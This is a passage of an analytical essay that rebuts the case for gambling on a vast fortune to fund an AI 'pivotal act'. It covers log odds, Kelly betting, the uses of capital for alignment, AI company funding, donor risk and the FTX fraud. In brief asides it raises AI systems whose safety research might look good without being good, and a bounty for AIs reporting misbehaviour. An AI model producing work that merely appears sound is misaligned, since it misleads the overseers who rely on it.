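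Maximizing the expected log odds of survival would thus lead pessimists to avoid gambles and optimists to take them. The argument for gambling requires the opposite, since it is aimed at people who think humanity is probably doomed.

Log odds have no upper or lower limit. Since a pivotal act is supposed to settle the outcome, a defender could argue that if a fortune could make survival completely certain, the gain would be infinite and any chance of it would be worth taking. But by the same reasoning, any chance of making catastrophe completely certain would be infinitely bad. Short of those extremes, the result depends on how close to certainty success would bring survival. In the example above, the gamble gains slightly if success brings survival to 99.9% and loses slightly if it brings it to 99%, and it's hard to believe that anyone can tell which of these a fortune would achieve.

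### Kelly betting

Replying in the same thread, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky defends log odds as a guide for the short run. He compares using them to a gambler's habit of betting only part of the money he has to bet with.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how large that part should be in 1956. Suppose a gambler can bet on double or nothing again and again, with a 60% chance of winning each time. Betting everything yields the highest average wealth, because each round multiplies it by 1.2 on average. But the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. If the gambler bets a fraction f of the bankroll instead, it grows in the long run at a rate per round of

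0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

This is highest when f is 0.2. The most likely result of ten rounds is six wins and four losses, which would leave the gambler about 22% richer. If the chance of winning is w, the best fraction of the bankroll to bet is 2w − 1, which is only 2% when the chance of winning is 51%.

In the reply's version, humanity's chance of survival is the bankroll, and people should look for ways to multiply it without risking all of it on one bet. This makes sense only if they expect more opportunities of the same kind later and don't expect any that would add a large amount of probability at once. The gains must also eventually diminish, as they do once survival becomes likely.

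A pivotal act seems to add a large amount of probability at once, for example by raising the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90%. Someone who thinks such an act is humanity's only hope therefore has reason to doubt that the reply's recommendation of log odds applies to their situation. They could answer that a pivotal act needs years of preparation, and that the chances of success multiply because every part of the preparation has to succeed. That's plausible, but then Kelly's rule applies to the preparation, including the search for money, and it never recommends staking everything on a bet that might lose.

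The commenter who had called the measure incoherent also argued that if you expected to keep gaining log odds, you would already have raised your estimate of survival, because today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates you expect to have later. So a person can't add expected future bits to an honest forecast. They have to compare the world in which a project happens with the world in which it doesn't, as Yudkowsky's original definition does by referring to how much dignity humanity would otherwise have had.

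This also explains why he expects a few helpful projects and a lot of bad news. A well-calibrated 1% estimate will end up at zero 99 times out of 100, however many useful things people do along the way.

The commenter did think log odds were useful as a temporary score. Programmers who train an AI to play a game often reward it for clearing levels or finding important objects, even though they want it to win the whole game. The AI would rarely learn anything if it were rewarded only for winning. The reply gives a similar explanation, that people pursue improvements in log odds that add up in the short term but aim for absolute probability in the long term.

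People disagree about whether Kelly's rule is more than a useful habit. The forum user creedofhubris quotes Kelly's own explanation that he chose the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to the total. Kelly said the choice had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. But "Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility" lists the appeal to repeated bets among bad arguments for the rule. It describes a game of 100 fair coin tosses, starting with $100, in which heads triples the stake and tails loses it. Kelly's method assumes that exactly 50 tosses will be heads and finds the best strategy for that case, which is to bet a quarter of the bankroll each time. With 50 heads, this turns $100 into about $36,000.

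Someone who bets everything will almost certainly finish with nothing. Yet their average winnings are vastly larger than a Kelly bettor's, because there is roughly one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> that every toss is heads. Kelly's method leaves that case out, but a person who values each dollar equally can't ignore it. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* describes such a person, called Bob, who keeps betting until he goes broke. Bob never looks back and thinks he was an idiot, since he knew this would probably happen and still thinks the bets were worth making.

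Bob's example suggests that repetition alone doesn't make it irrational to stake everything. If only survival matters, the final aim has to be to maximize its overall probability, and the reply reaches the same conclusion. For somebody deciding whether to pursue a fortune, using log odds then favors small stakes in the short run and adds nothing to plain probability in the long run. Neither result supports a reckless gamble.

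### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, prefers the phrase "play to your outs" because "dying with dignity" reminds him of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind does better to work out which unlikely draws would win, and be ready to use them, than to limit the damage.

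Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different frame of mind. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* warns people not to settle on one clever scheme and assume it will work, and says they may have to spend most of their time looking for outs. But it allows them to work on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts look unlikely. If survival requires three independent things, each with a 10% chance, the overall chance is 0.1%. Doubling the chance of any one of them raises this to 0.2%, a gain of one bit. If the other two were 90% likely, doubling the remaining 10% chance would still gain about one bit, but it would add 8 percentage points to the chance of survival instead of 0.1. Measuring progress in bits therefore helps show that the work is necessary, but obscures how much its effect on survival depends on everyone else's work.

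Several commenters thought the comparison to a card game was too simple. A *Magic* player can look through the deck and count the outs, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who concentrate on the ways they can think of may ruin other ways without noticing. One commenter added that if one out is that things are less bad than they look, ordinary good play is usually better than a desperate move. Another pictured a hundred people each playing to their own outs and getting in one another's way.

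Some also worried that the phrase would inspire dangerous plans. It's much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment, so a slogan that inspires many good plans could still be harmful if it inspires a few dangerous ones. Ladish replied that people with rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. This is less reassuring about plans to make money than about violent ones, because a reckless businessman may succeed for a while before he fails, and can do more harm as a result because more people will have trusted him with their savings.

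In the gamble described above, most of humanity's chance of survival came from cases in which the attempt at a fortune failed. The overall chance was 1.001%, and those cases contributed 0.891 points of it, so if humanity survives, there's an 89% chance that it does so without the fortune. A losing player can plan only for their out, the draw that could still win, because the other games are lost anyway. Somebody determined to get rich can't treat the fortune as their out in this sense, because humanity can survive without it.

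## What vast capital could buy

Even if survival requires a pivotal act, step 2 may be wrong that the act requires vast capital. Whether it does depends on what money can buy and how much more a huge sum achieves than a modest one.

### Three shapes of return

Returns to money can diminish, so that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. They can be proportional, so that twice the money achieves twice as much. Or they can have a threshold below which money achieves little, as with a bridge, which is useless until it is finished.

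Suppose a donor can either give away $200 million for certain or take a 1% chance of having $20 billion to give away. The average sum is the same. The table shows what each choice achieves on average, as a share of what the full $20 billion would achieve.

| How results depend on money | $200 million for certain | 1% chance of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (square root) | 10% | 1% |
| Proportional | 1% | 1% |
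| Threshold at $10 billion | 0% | 1% |

Only the threshold makes the long shot better.

Few people can give $200 million. Someone with a good salary might give $2 million over a career, and a 1% chance of $20 billion is worth a hundred times that on average. The gamble could then be the better choice even without a threshold, but the reason would be its high expected value, which would equally favor a gamble to fund malaria nets. The argument has to identify a threshold to show that the need for a pivotal act creates a need for a fortune.

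The threshold also has to apply to one person's money rather than to the total from all donors. Suppose a plan needs $10 billion, and other donors are equally likely to give any amount from nothing to $20 billion. A certain gift of $200 million raises the plan's chance of being fully funded from 50% to 51%. A 1% chance of giving $20 billion raises it only to 50.5%, because half the time the other donors would have fully funded the plan anyway. The certain gift therefore helps twice as much, even though the plan has a threshold.

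### Alignment research

Vast capital could most obviously buy alignment research, though the returns probably diminish. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a 2021 forum post, guesses that the world was spending $100 million a year on alignment and that the rate of progress grows with the square root of spending, so doubling the rate takes four times the money. On those assumptions, spending $2 billion a year would make progress √20, or about 4.5, times as fast, and researchers would do about 22 years' work, at the earlier rate, in five.

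The author said openly that the numbers were made up. The square root was loosely based on Price's law, which holds that about half the papers in a field are written by a group whose size is the square root of the number of people in it. The author expected the rule to work only while there were plenty of capable people left to hire. The post predates ChatGPT and its author no longer endorses it, so it isn't evidence of what $2 billion would achieve, but it illustrates what diminishing returns would mean.

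At $100 million a year, the research takes 22 years and costs $2.2 billion. Finishing it in five years costs $10 billion. The extra $8 billion or so saves 17 years, which would be well worth the money if AGI were five years away. It is implausible that $50 billion a year would finish the work in a single year, as the same formula implies, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

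A deadline would create the missing threshold if we knew how much work alignment needs. If it takes exactly 22 years' work and AGI arrives in five years, $2 billion a year is just enough, and $1 billion a year, which pays for about 16 years' work, achieves nothing. But nobody knows how much work alignment needs. If it is equally likely to need any amount up to 40 years' work, the chance of finishing in time is about 13% at $100 million a year, 40% at $1 billion and 56% at $2 billion. Because the threshold could be anywhere in that range, more money raises the chance gradually, and returns still diminish.

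### The time of leading researchers

A donor could also try to hire the smartest people alive. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggested offering people such as winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics about $5 million each to spend a year on alignment. Under this proposal, experienced alignment researchers would name the people they most wanted.

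Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to work. He argues that famous geniuses mostly come from fields where people quickly find out whether a result is right, and may do much worse without that feedback. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties in alignment are, and the donors couldn't tell whether their work was any good. Colbourn replied that somebody should at least try it.

His examples are mixed. Huawei recruited four Fields medallists, but they all kept working close to their old subjects. Scott Aaronson moved into alignment, apparently because readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on it and OpenAI then made him a serious offer.

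Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to Colbourn's plan. A hundred fellows would cost $500 million a year, and he was willing to put in a significant part of his own wealth. But after many private enquiries, he couldn't find a prestigious organisation to run it. By the time he published the plan, he had come to think that a worldwide moratorium on AGI was more urgent.

*Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposes paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for three months, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers can't refute. The author expects them all to fail, but hopes they would go back to their jobs believing that alignment is a real, unsolved problem.

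Commenters on the post made some of the few explicit guesses about how returns depend on scale. One would be surprised if the second 500 researchers were worth more than the first 500. Another guessed that returns increase up to somewhere between 10 and 100 researchers and then fall, perhaps with jumps at round numbers that would make the news. At $1 million per researcher, a donor would pass that point with $10 million to $100 million, a large sum but not vast capital.

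Paying people to stop building AI would cost much more. Another commenter put the number of ordinary AI researchers at well over 10,000, and giving 10,000 people $1 million a year to do something else would cost $10 billion a year. This does need vast capital, but it probably wouldn't work. Companies would train replacements, and the payments would give people a reason to become AI researchers.

### Political influence

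The 2021 post listed several ways to delay AGI that cost far less than $2 billion a year, including persuading OpenAI's leaders and persuading leading researchers not to deploy a misaligned system. Another was getting the American government to tighten export controls, a step its author said wouldn't need an act of Congress. All of these depend mostly on a convincing case and knowing the right people. One reader doubted that governments ever restrict a technology because of a careful argument, and thought it would take a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks.

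Money helps in politics, but opponents can spend it too. Suppose a campaign's chance of success equals its share of what both sides spend, and the other side spends $200 million. Spending $50 million gives a 20% chance, $200 million gives 50% and $1.8 billion gives 90%, so each additional dollar adds less. If the opponents then raise their own spending to $1.8 billion, the chance falls to 50%. AI companies with a great deal to lose could easily afford this.

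A well-run campaign might still be the best use of a large gift, since it could lead to the treaty that Yudkowsky now wants. But Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign cost only about $1.1 billion, so a donor can fund a large political campaign without tens of billions of dollars.

### A frontier laboratory

The minimum amount of money needed is much clearer for anyone who wants to build the most advanced AI. In 2015, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Elon Musk told them to announce $1 billion so that they wouldn't sound hopeless. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others. By 2017 its founders had realised that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

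Their reasoning appears in emails that OpenAI (2024) published later that year in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, argued in July 2017 that even clever researchers couldn't build AGI on computers that were too slow, just as physicists can't learn how the universe works with a particle accelerator that is too small. He had reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough. With the funding, he wrote, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". That sounds much like a plan for a pivotal act, and he called the money the biggest part of the plan outside the founders' control.

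In December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change. He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

This is the best evidence for step 2, because people who were trying to make AGI safe decided that modest sums were useless. But they then turned to investors instead of setting out to make private fortunes. Brockman had told Musk that January that the people he was talking to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". OpenAI created a capped-profit company in 2019 and raised the billions from investors. The founders had got that far on roughly $135 million of donations, and investors wanted evidence that they could build AGI.

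A private fortune would also no longer be enough. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It lost more in those three months than Sutskever had expected the hardware for AGI to cost in total. A $20 billion fortune would cover losses at that rate for less than six months. It would not buy control of the company either, since it would pay for only 1.6% of OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation of its November funding round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

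Seeking capital can also change what people want. During the 2017 negotiations over a company that didn't exist yet, Musk asked for a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman, who had helped found a nonprofit partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, nearly agreed before they told him that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They admitted that they hadn't pushed back earlier because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

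### Whether the money speeds up the race

People who fear AI can object that raising billions of dollars to build it pays for more chips and researchers and makes competitors spend more to keep up. The threshold Musk described depended largely on how much Google was spending, and each company that raises enough to cross it pushes it higher for the next.

The usual answer is that someone will build AGI anyway. Altman reasoned in a 2015 email that if AI was going to happen regardless, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

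Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, gave a more specific reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It said that some serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers need to work with the most capable models, which requires an organisation able to build them. It also hoped to influence policy and industry practices. It acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because safety research could hasten the spread of dangerous technology.

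An investor who fears AI can argue along similar lines. If well-known founders can raise money from anyone, refusing to invest doesn't slow AI development, while investing produces profits to spend on safety. This plan works only if the investor can sell the shares in time, which is least likely if AGI comes soon.

The history of these companies makes the argument that "it will happen anyway" less convincing. OpenAI was meant to be a safer alternative to Google. Some of its staff left and founded Anthropic, and Musk, who had also left, started xAI in 2023. Each new company could say it was only joining an existing race, but each added a competitor, so the argument is partly true because so many people have acted on it.

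Brockman wrote in his January 2018 email that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race", and that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. This is the right attitude, but acting on it will be expensive for a company that has taken billions from investors.

Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether it has kept it. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small language model for people to run on their own computers. He said one advantage was that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison 2026). Any businessman would welcome fewer competitors, and someone worried about a race might too.

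The companies have a better case on influence. Altman probably wouldn't have promised to match Amodei's commitment on outside evaluators if Amodei had been running a small research institute. Whether that influence is worth the extra speed depends mostly on when a company joined the race. In 2015 few organisations were trying to build AGI, and a new one could speed up the race a great deal. One more company today would speed it up only a little, but would also have little influence over it.

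### The money that already exists

Anyone seeking wealth to fund AI safety also has to consider how much money is already on its way. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares worth about $130 billion when the company reorganised in 2025, according to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion by the end of that year, and that it had made about $41 million in grants during the year. Those grants came to about one dollar for every $4,000 it held.

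The foundation's stake was worth about $180 billion after OpenAI's fundraising of March 2026. If its share of the company has hardly changed since, the stake would be worth roughly $260 billion at November's valuation. In March the foundation pledged $1 billion, partly to address the job losses it expects AI to cause (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). Its programmes include curing diseases as well as what it calls AI resilience, so only part of the money will go towards preventing a catastrophe.

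Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In October 2026, the pledged shares were worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. A month later, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the pledged shares were worth $112 billion, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A fall in the share price could reduce that amount just as quickly. According to the company's filing, the pledge is voluntary and revocable.

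Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the flotation price. The company will own the fund and decide how to spend it. It says it won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. That rules out funding a political campaign for a treaty, which may be the most useful thing such a fund could do.

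It is uncertain how much of this wealth donors will give away each year. Pollard quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The earlier estimate of $50 billion is higher but of the same order of magnitude. Most of either sum could go to global health, animal welfare or scientific research, since many of the donors care about those causes too.

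Spending on AI itself is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). A fortune of $20 billion would match about ten days of that spending. In the Manifund talk *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), the head of a nonprofit that funds safety projects estimated that the world spends between 100 and 1,000 times as much on AI as on making it safe.

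That ratio seems to be an overwhelming argument for spending more on safety. It is a weaker argument for trying to outspend the companies, which no private donor can do, and it doesn't show that another very rich donor would find good projects to fund.

### Whether money or projects are scarcer

In spring 2026 the forum user DC drew attention to a $20,000 prize for essays on how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its $180 billion. According to the announcement, nobody seemed to have a concrete idea of how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI go well. The prize is oddly small for advice on spending that much, but it would be more surprising if good plans already existed.

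A long reply, which its author had ChatGPT write up, recommended that the foundation use its first two or three years to learn how to give money away well, rather than spend quickly. Where the foundation can define success, it should pay for results, and set aside 5–10% of each such programme to reward people who show how grantees could cheat. Outsiders should handle any grant that might affect OpenAI, and grantees should be free to publish bad news about the company. The plan allots $450 million to $850 million to the first year, less than half a percent of the foundation's stake.

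*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues for moving much faster, because AGI may be close. It proposes that donors be spending between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety within two or three years. Ordinary ways to spend more, such as higher salaries and faster hiring, can't absorb that much in time, so most of the money would pay for AI systems to do safety research.

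These proposals conflict mainly because they assume different dates for the arrival of AGI. A foundation that spends three years learning to give well has wasted that time if AGI arrives in two. But automated research might look good without being good, and Yudkowsky's worry that donors can't tell good alignment work from bad applies at least as much to work by AIs as to work by Fields medallists.

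*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* lists options including paying AI systems a bounty for reporting misbehaviour by themselves or other AIs. The list is meant for when donors have used up the much better opportunities that exist for now. This implies that returns are already expected to fall as spending grows.

Training more researchers is a more familiar idea, but it requires supervisors as well as money. *How to turn money into AI safety* recommends paying for many more internships, and notes that supervising interns leaves supervisors less time for their own research. Even if a donor doubled such a programme's budget immediately, it would take years to double the number of people able to teach in it.

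Cash for a particular charity or project can be very scarce even while prospective donors with hundreds of billions of dollars are looking for projects to fund. Much of the new wealth is still in shares, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". An organisation can't hire people now with money it might receive next year.

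For someone considering spending ten years pursuing a fortune, the future supply of funding matters more than this year's. Suppose they succeed and give $2 billion a year to alignment research, and that the square-root rule holds. If the world would otherwise be spending $100 million a year, as in the 2021 estimate, their money makes progress about 4.6 times as fast. If other people have got rich first and a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year goes to the same research, their money makes progress only about 24% faster.

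Someone who can start a good research group, or judge which ones deserve funding, becomes more valuable as that money arrives. They can begin this work now, without first pursuing a one-in-a-hundred chance at vast wealth.

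## The expected value of gambling for a fortune

Almost everyone who tries to make tens of billions of dollars will fail. According to step 4, the attempt can still be worth more than a modest, guaranteed contribution. Few people would reason that way about their own savings, but giving money away differs from spending it on yourself.

### Why donors can take more risk

Before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried gave an interview to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The 80,000 Hours summary of the episode compared two choices. Someone who can keep $1 million for certain, or take a 10% chance of $15 million, should take the million, because losing would be devastating and winning would make them barely happier. But someone who can donate $1 billion for certain, or take a 10% chance of donating $15 billion, should gamble, because the gamble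 is worth $1.5 billion on average.

When you spend money on yourself, your second million buys things you want less than what you bought with the first. But a donor's money adds to what others give. If a cause already has $20 billion, its best projects are funded with or without that donor, and the next $15 billion may do nearly as much good per dollar as the next $1 billion.

The square-root rule from the research example, applied to all the money a cause receives, shows how much this matters.

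| Money from other donors | Value of the gamble, if the certain $1 billion is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 |
| $4 billion | 1.00 |
| $20 billion | 1.31 |
| $100 billion | 1.45 |

As other people give more, the value of the gamble approaches 1.5, its value to a risk-neutral donor.

Bankman-Fried thought donors could give a great deal before returns fell. Fighting a single tropical disease can cost $1 billion a year, he said, so donors could probably spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good things to fund. Wiblin suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for a private person but "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

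But his $100 billion covers every way of doing good. Someone who wants to pay for a pivotal act has far fewer ways to spend the money, so they can't use that figure.

### Where the reasoning stops working

Bankman-Fried's own rule was a poor fit for him. Wiblin introduced him as the biggest source of funding committed to effective altruist projects and longtermist ones, which aim to protect the far future. A donor that large is closer to the top of the table than the bottom, because the cause would have much less money without them.

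After the collapse, Wiblin wrote that it would be "severely misguided" to treat every dollar as doing the same amount of good. He said returns fall faster in narrow causes, and that he would lean towards the certain billion. One reader disagreed, arguing that the certain billion is better only if an extra $15 billion would cut the value of the last dollar to roughly a third of the first's. The arithmetic is right if the value falls steadily, since the average dollar of the $15 billion would then be worth two thirds of the first. A fall that steep seems likely for a field spending $100 million a year, which was the 2021 estimate for alignment, but less likely for a field that already expects tens of billions.

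Donors also tend to lose money at the same time. Suppose ten donors each get the choice that 80,000 Hours described, and nobody else funds the cause. If they all take the certain money, the cause receives $10 billion. If they all gamble independently, it receives $15 billion on average, with a 35% chance of getting nothing. By the square-root rule, these gambles are together worth 96% as much as the certain $10 billion. If the donors all bet on the same thing, the average is still $15 billion, but the chance of getting nothing is 90%, and the bet is worth only 39% as much as the certain $10 billion.

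Much of the money now expected to go to AI safety is in shares of AI companies. If investors lost confidence in AI, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders would have less to give at the same time. So a new donor who made a fortune in an unrelated industry would be more useful than one who made the same fortune in AI.

The comparison also leaves out the harm a failed gamble can do to other people. On average, the gamble leads to $500 million more in donations than the certain billion. But it fails nine times in ten, so the advantage would disappear if each failure did about $560 million of damage to others. A founder holding other people's money could easily do that much damage, though one who loses only their own savings won't.

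### What happened at FTX

When Bankman-Fried was considering starting FTX, his trading firm, Alameda Research, was already doing well. He told Wiblin he had thought there was at least an 80% chance he could build a better exchange than the existing ones, but had no idea how to get anyone to use it. Overall he gave FTX a 20% chance of being at all successful, which made him the most optimistic person at the company. The biggest exchanges were making a few billion dollars a year, so even after dividing by five and discounting further, he thought the attempt might be worth about $1 billion.

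That was a sensible way to think about starting a lawful business, but he recommended the same approach for a whole career. He told students at Stanford that if they were earning to give and thought they had more than a 30% chance of reaching their target, they almost certainly weren't being ambitious enough. He said they should probably choose a path on which the median amount they'd donate was about zero, which is the same reasoning as step 4 but without the AI.

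Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths couldn't interact, because otherwise people from one might have settled the other anyway. On that assumption, he raised no objection to playing on. When Cowen said that this would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence".

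Each round multiplies the average number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds the average is 1.22, but there is only a 0.12% chance that anything is left. After a hundred rounds the average is above 7, and the chance that anything is left is about 6 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Someone who goes by expected value will always want another round, and if nobody stops the game, they are certain to lose everything eventually.

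Someone who cares only about survival would refuse even the first round, because playing it lowers the chance of survival from 100% to 51%. Bankman-Fried's answer therefore follows from thinking that two worlds are twice as good as one, not from wanting to save the world.

FTX collapsed within a year of Bankman-Fried's interview with Wiblin. He had told Wiblin there was less than a 10% chance that he would end up giving away under $1 billion, and he had given between $50 million and $100 million by then. Prosecutors said he had stolen $8 billion from FTX's customers to cover losses at Alameda, as The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reports. Investors lost another $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*.

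Three of Bankman-Fried's former deputies pleaded guilty and testified against him, including Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda. At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan mentioned a bet that Bankman-Fried had reportedly told Ellison he would take, a coin flip that would either destroy the world or make it twice as good (Rowe, 2024, *Even in his final hour, Sam Bankman-Fried insisted FTX was a crisis*). The judge thought his willingness to take such a bet made him dangerous.

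If that report is exact, the expected value of the coin flip equals what the world already has, because the flip offers an even chance of nothing or twice as much. A risk-neutral person would have no reason to take the bet.

Along with the 25-year sentence, Kaplan ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11 billion. On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. The appeals court rejected this argument on 12 June 2026. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the court held that the fraud was complete once customers' deposits went to Alameda, even if he sincerely expected to pay them back.

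In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, saying in his petition that there were always more than enough assets to repay customers (The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026)). In late October the court hadn't set a date for deciding whether to hear it, and the government's reply was due on 16 November (EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026)). He has also asked President Trump for a pardon, which the White House has publicly declined, according to Protos.

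None of this shows that he wanted to carry out a pivotal act. When Wiblin asked which grants he was proud of, he talked first about lobbying for pandemic preparedness. FTX is a test of gambling for a fortune to give away, whichever cause receives the money.

### Whether the method failed or the man did

In *The Tragedy of SBF*, Aaronson comes fairly close to saying that expected-value reasoning failed in Bankman-Fried's case. Michael Lewis's book about the case convinced Aaronson that Bankman-Fried really did believe in double or nothing. Bankman-Fried kept taking gambles he thought were favourable, even when the stakes were his customers' savings, his own freedom and all the good he might do later.

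But a careful calculation would probably have favored stopping. Aaronson points out that FTX earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year in fees and could have gone on doing so honestly. Suppose an honest FTX would have given Bankman-Fried $15 billion to donate, and using customers' money would raise this to $20 billion if he got away with it. If he was caught, he would have nothing to donate and would have done $8 billion of damage. The fraud then has the higher expected value only if he is at least 82% likely to get away with it. Counting the damage to effective altruism's reputation would raise that figure. Kaplan similarly said that Bankman-Fried had "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

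A commenter on Aaronson's post doubted that the honest business would have been so valuable. The commenter said people wanted to trade on FTX because Alameda was willing to trade there at a loss, and Alameda could do that only because FTX gave it almost unlimited credit. If an honest FTX would have produced $5 billion, the required chance of escape falls from 82% to 46%.

The recovery of the customers' money doesn't help his case much either. By mid-2026 the bankruptcy estate had scheduled payments that would bring most customers to 105% of their approved claims, but it valued those claims at November 2022 prices. Someone whose coins had tripled in price since then would get back about 35% of what they were now worth. The recovery also depended partly on luck, since one of the investments was an early stake in Anthropic, so it doesn't show that the bet was a good one.

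Aaronson wishes somebody had persuaded Bankman-Fried to value money logarithmically, as the Kelly rule does, and some readers attacked Aaronson for treating a crime as a technical mistake. Even leaving aside that fraud is wrong, the mistake wasn't only technical, because whether the gamble was worth taking depended on how likely Bankman-Fried was to get caught and how much good he would do with the money, and he had the strongest motive to be optimistic about both.

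So he reasoned badly, but that only partly defends the method. It requires honest estimates, and people who set out to make $20 billion usually have a strong desire for a particular answer.

### A chain of small chances

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an honest person with no special advantages wants to get rich to pay for a pivotal act, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the fortune. If they make it, there's a 10% chance that money was what the act lacked. If it was, the act has a 20% chance of working, and if it works, humanity's chance of survival rises by 50 percentage points.

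| Step | Chance or size | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| They make the fortune | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Money was what was missing | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The act works | 20% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Survival becomes likelier | 50 points | 1 in 100,000 |

The attempt therefore raises the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that equals 80,000 lives saved on average. This is far more than most people save in a career, so it's easy to see why somebody might quit their job to try.

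But suppose there's also a 10% chance that the attempt backfires and lowers the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points. The attempt might start another AI company and speed up the race, or end in a scandal that makes officials stop listening to people who worry about AI. The expected cost is 10% of 0.01 points, or 0.001 points, which cancels the benefit.

A badly executed attempt can cause harm even if it never makes a fortune, while the benefit requires several unlikely things to happen in a row. The attempt is worthwhile at a 5% chance of such a small loss and harmful at 20%, but it's hard to believe that anyone could tell either from a 10% chance.

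The answer depends heavily on the chance of making the fortune. Someone with a 20% chance would, if the other numbers stayed the same, raise the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, and the same backfire would hardly matter. But very few people have a 20% chance of making tens of billions of dollars, and the argument is supposed to work for anyone with even a small chance.

Step 4 also holds only if the gamble beats the alternative of working as a researcher. If 1,000 researchers together raise the chance of survival by 5 percentage points, each contributes 0.005 points on average, five times the gamble's contribution before subtracting any harm from backfire. The researcher's figure is also a guess, but the contribution depends on fewer things going right.

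### Fanaticism

Even if the attempt could never backfire, many people would hesitate to give up a guaranteed good for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a much larger one. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that such a trade can be right, however small the chance. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that, for any modest good and any probability above zero, there is some larger good such that a gamble with that probability of winning it, and otherwise nothing, is better than the modest good for certain.

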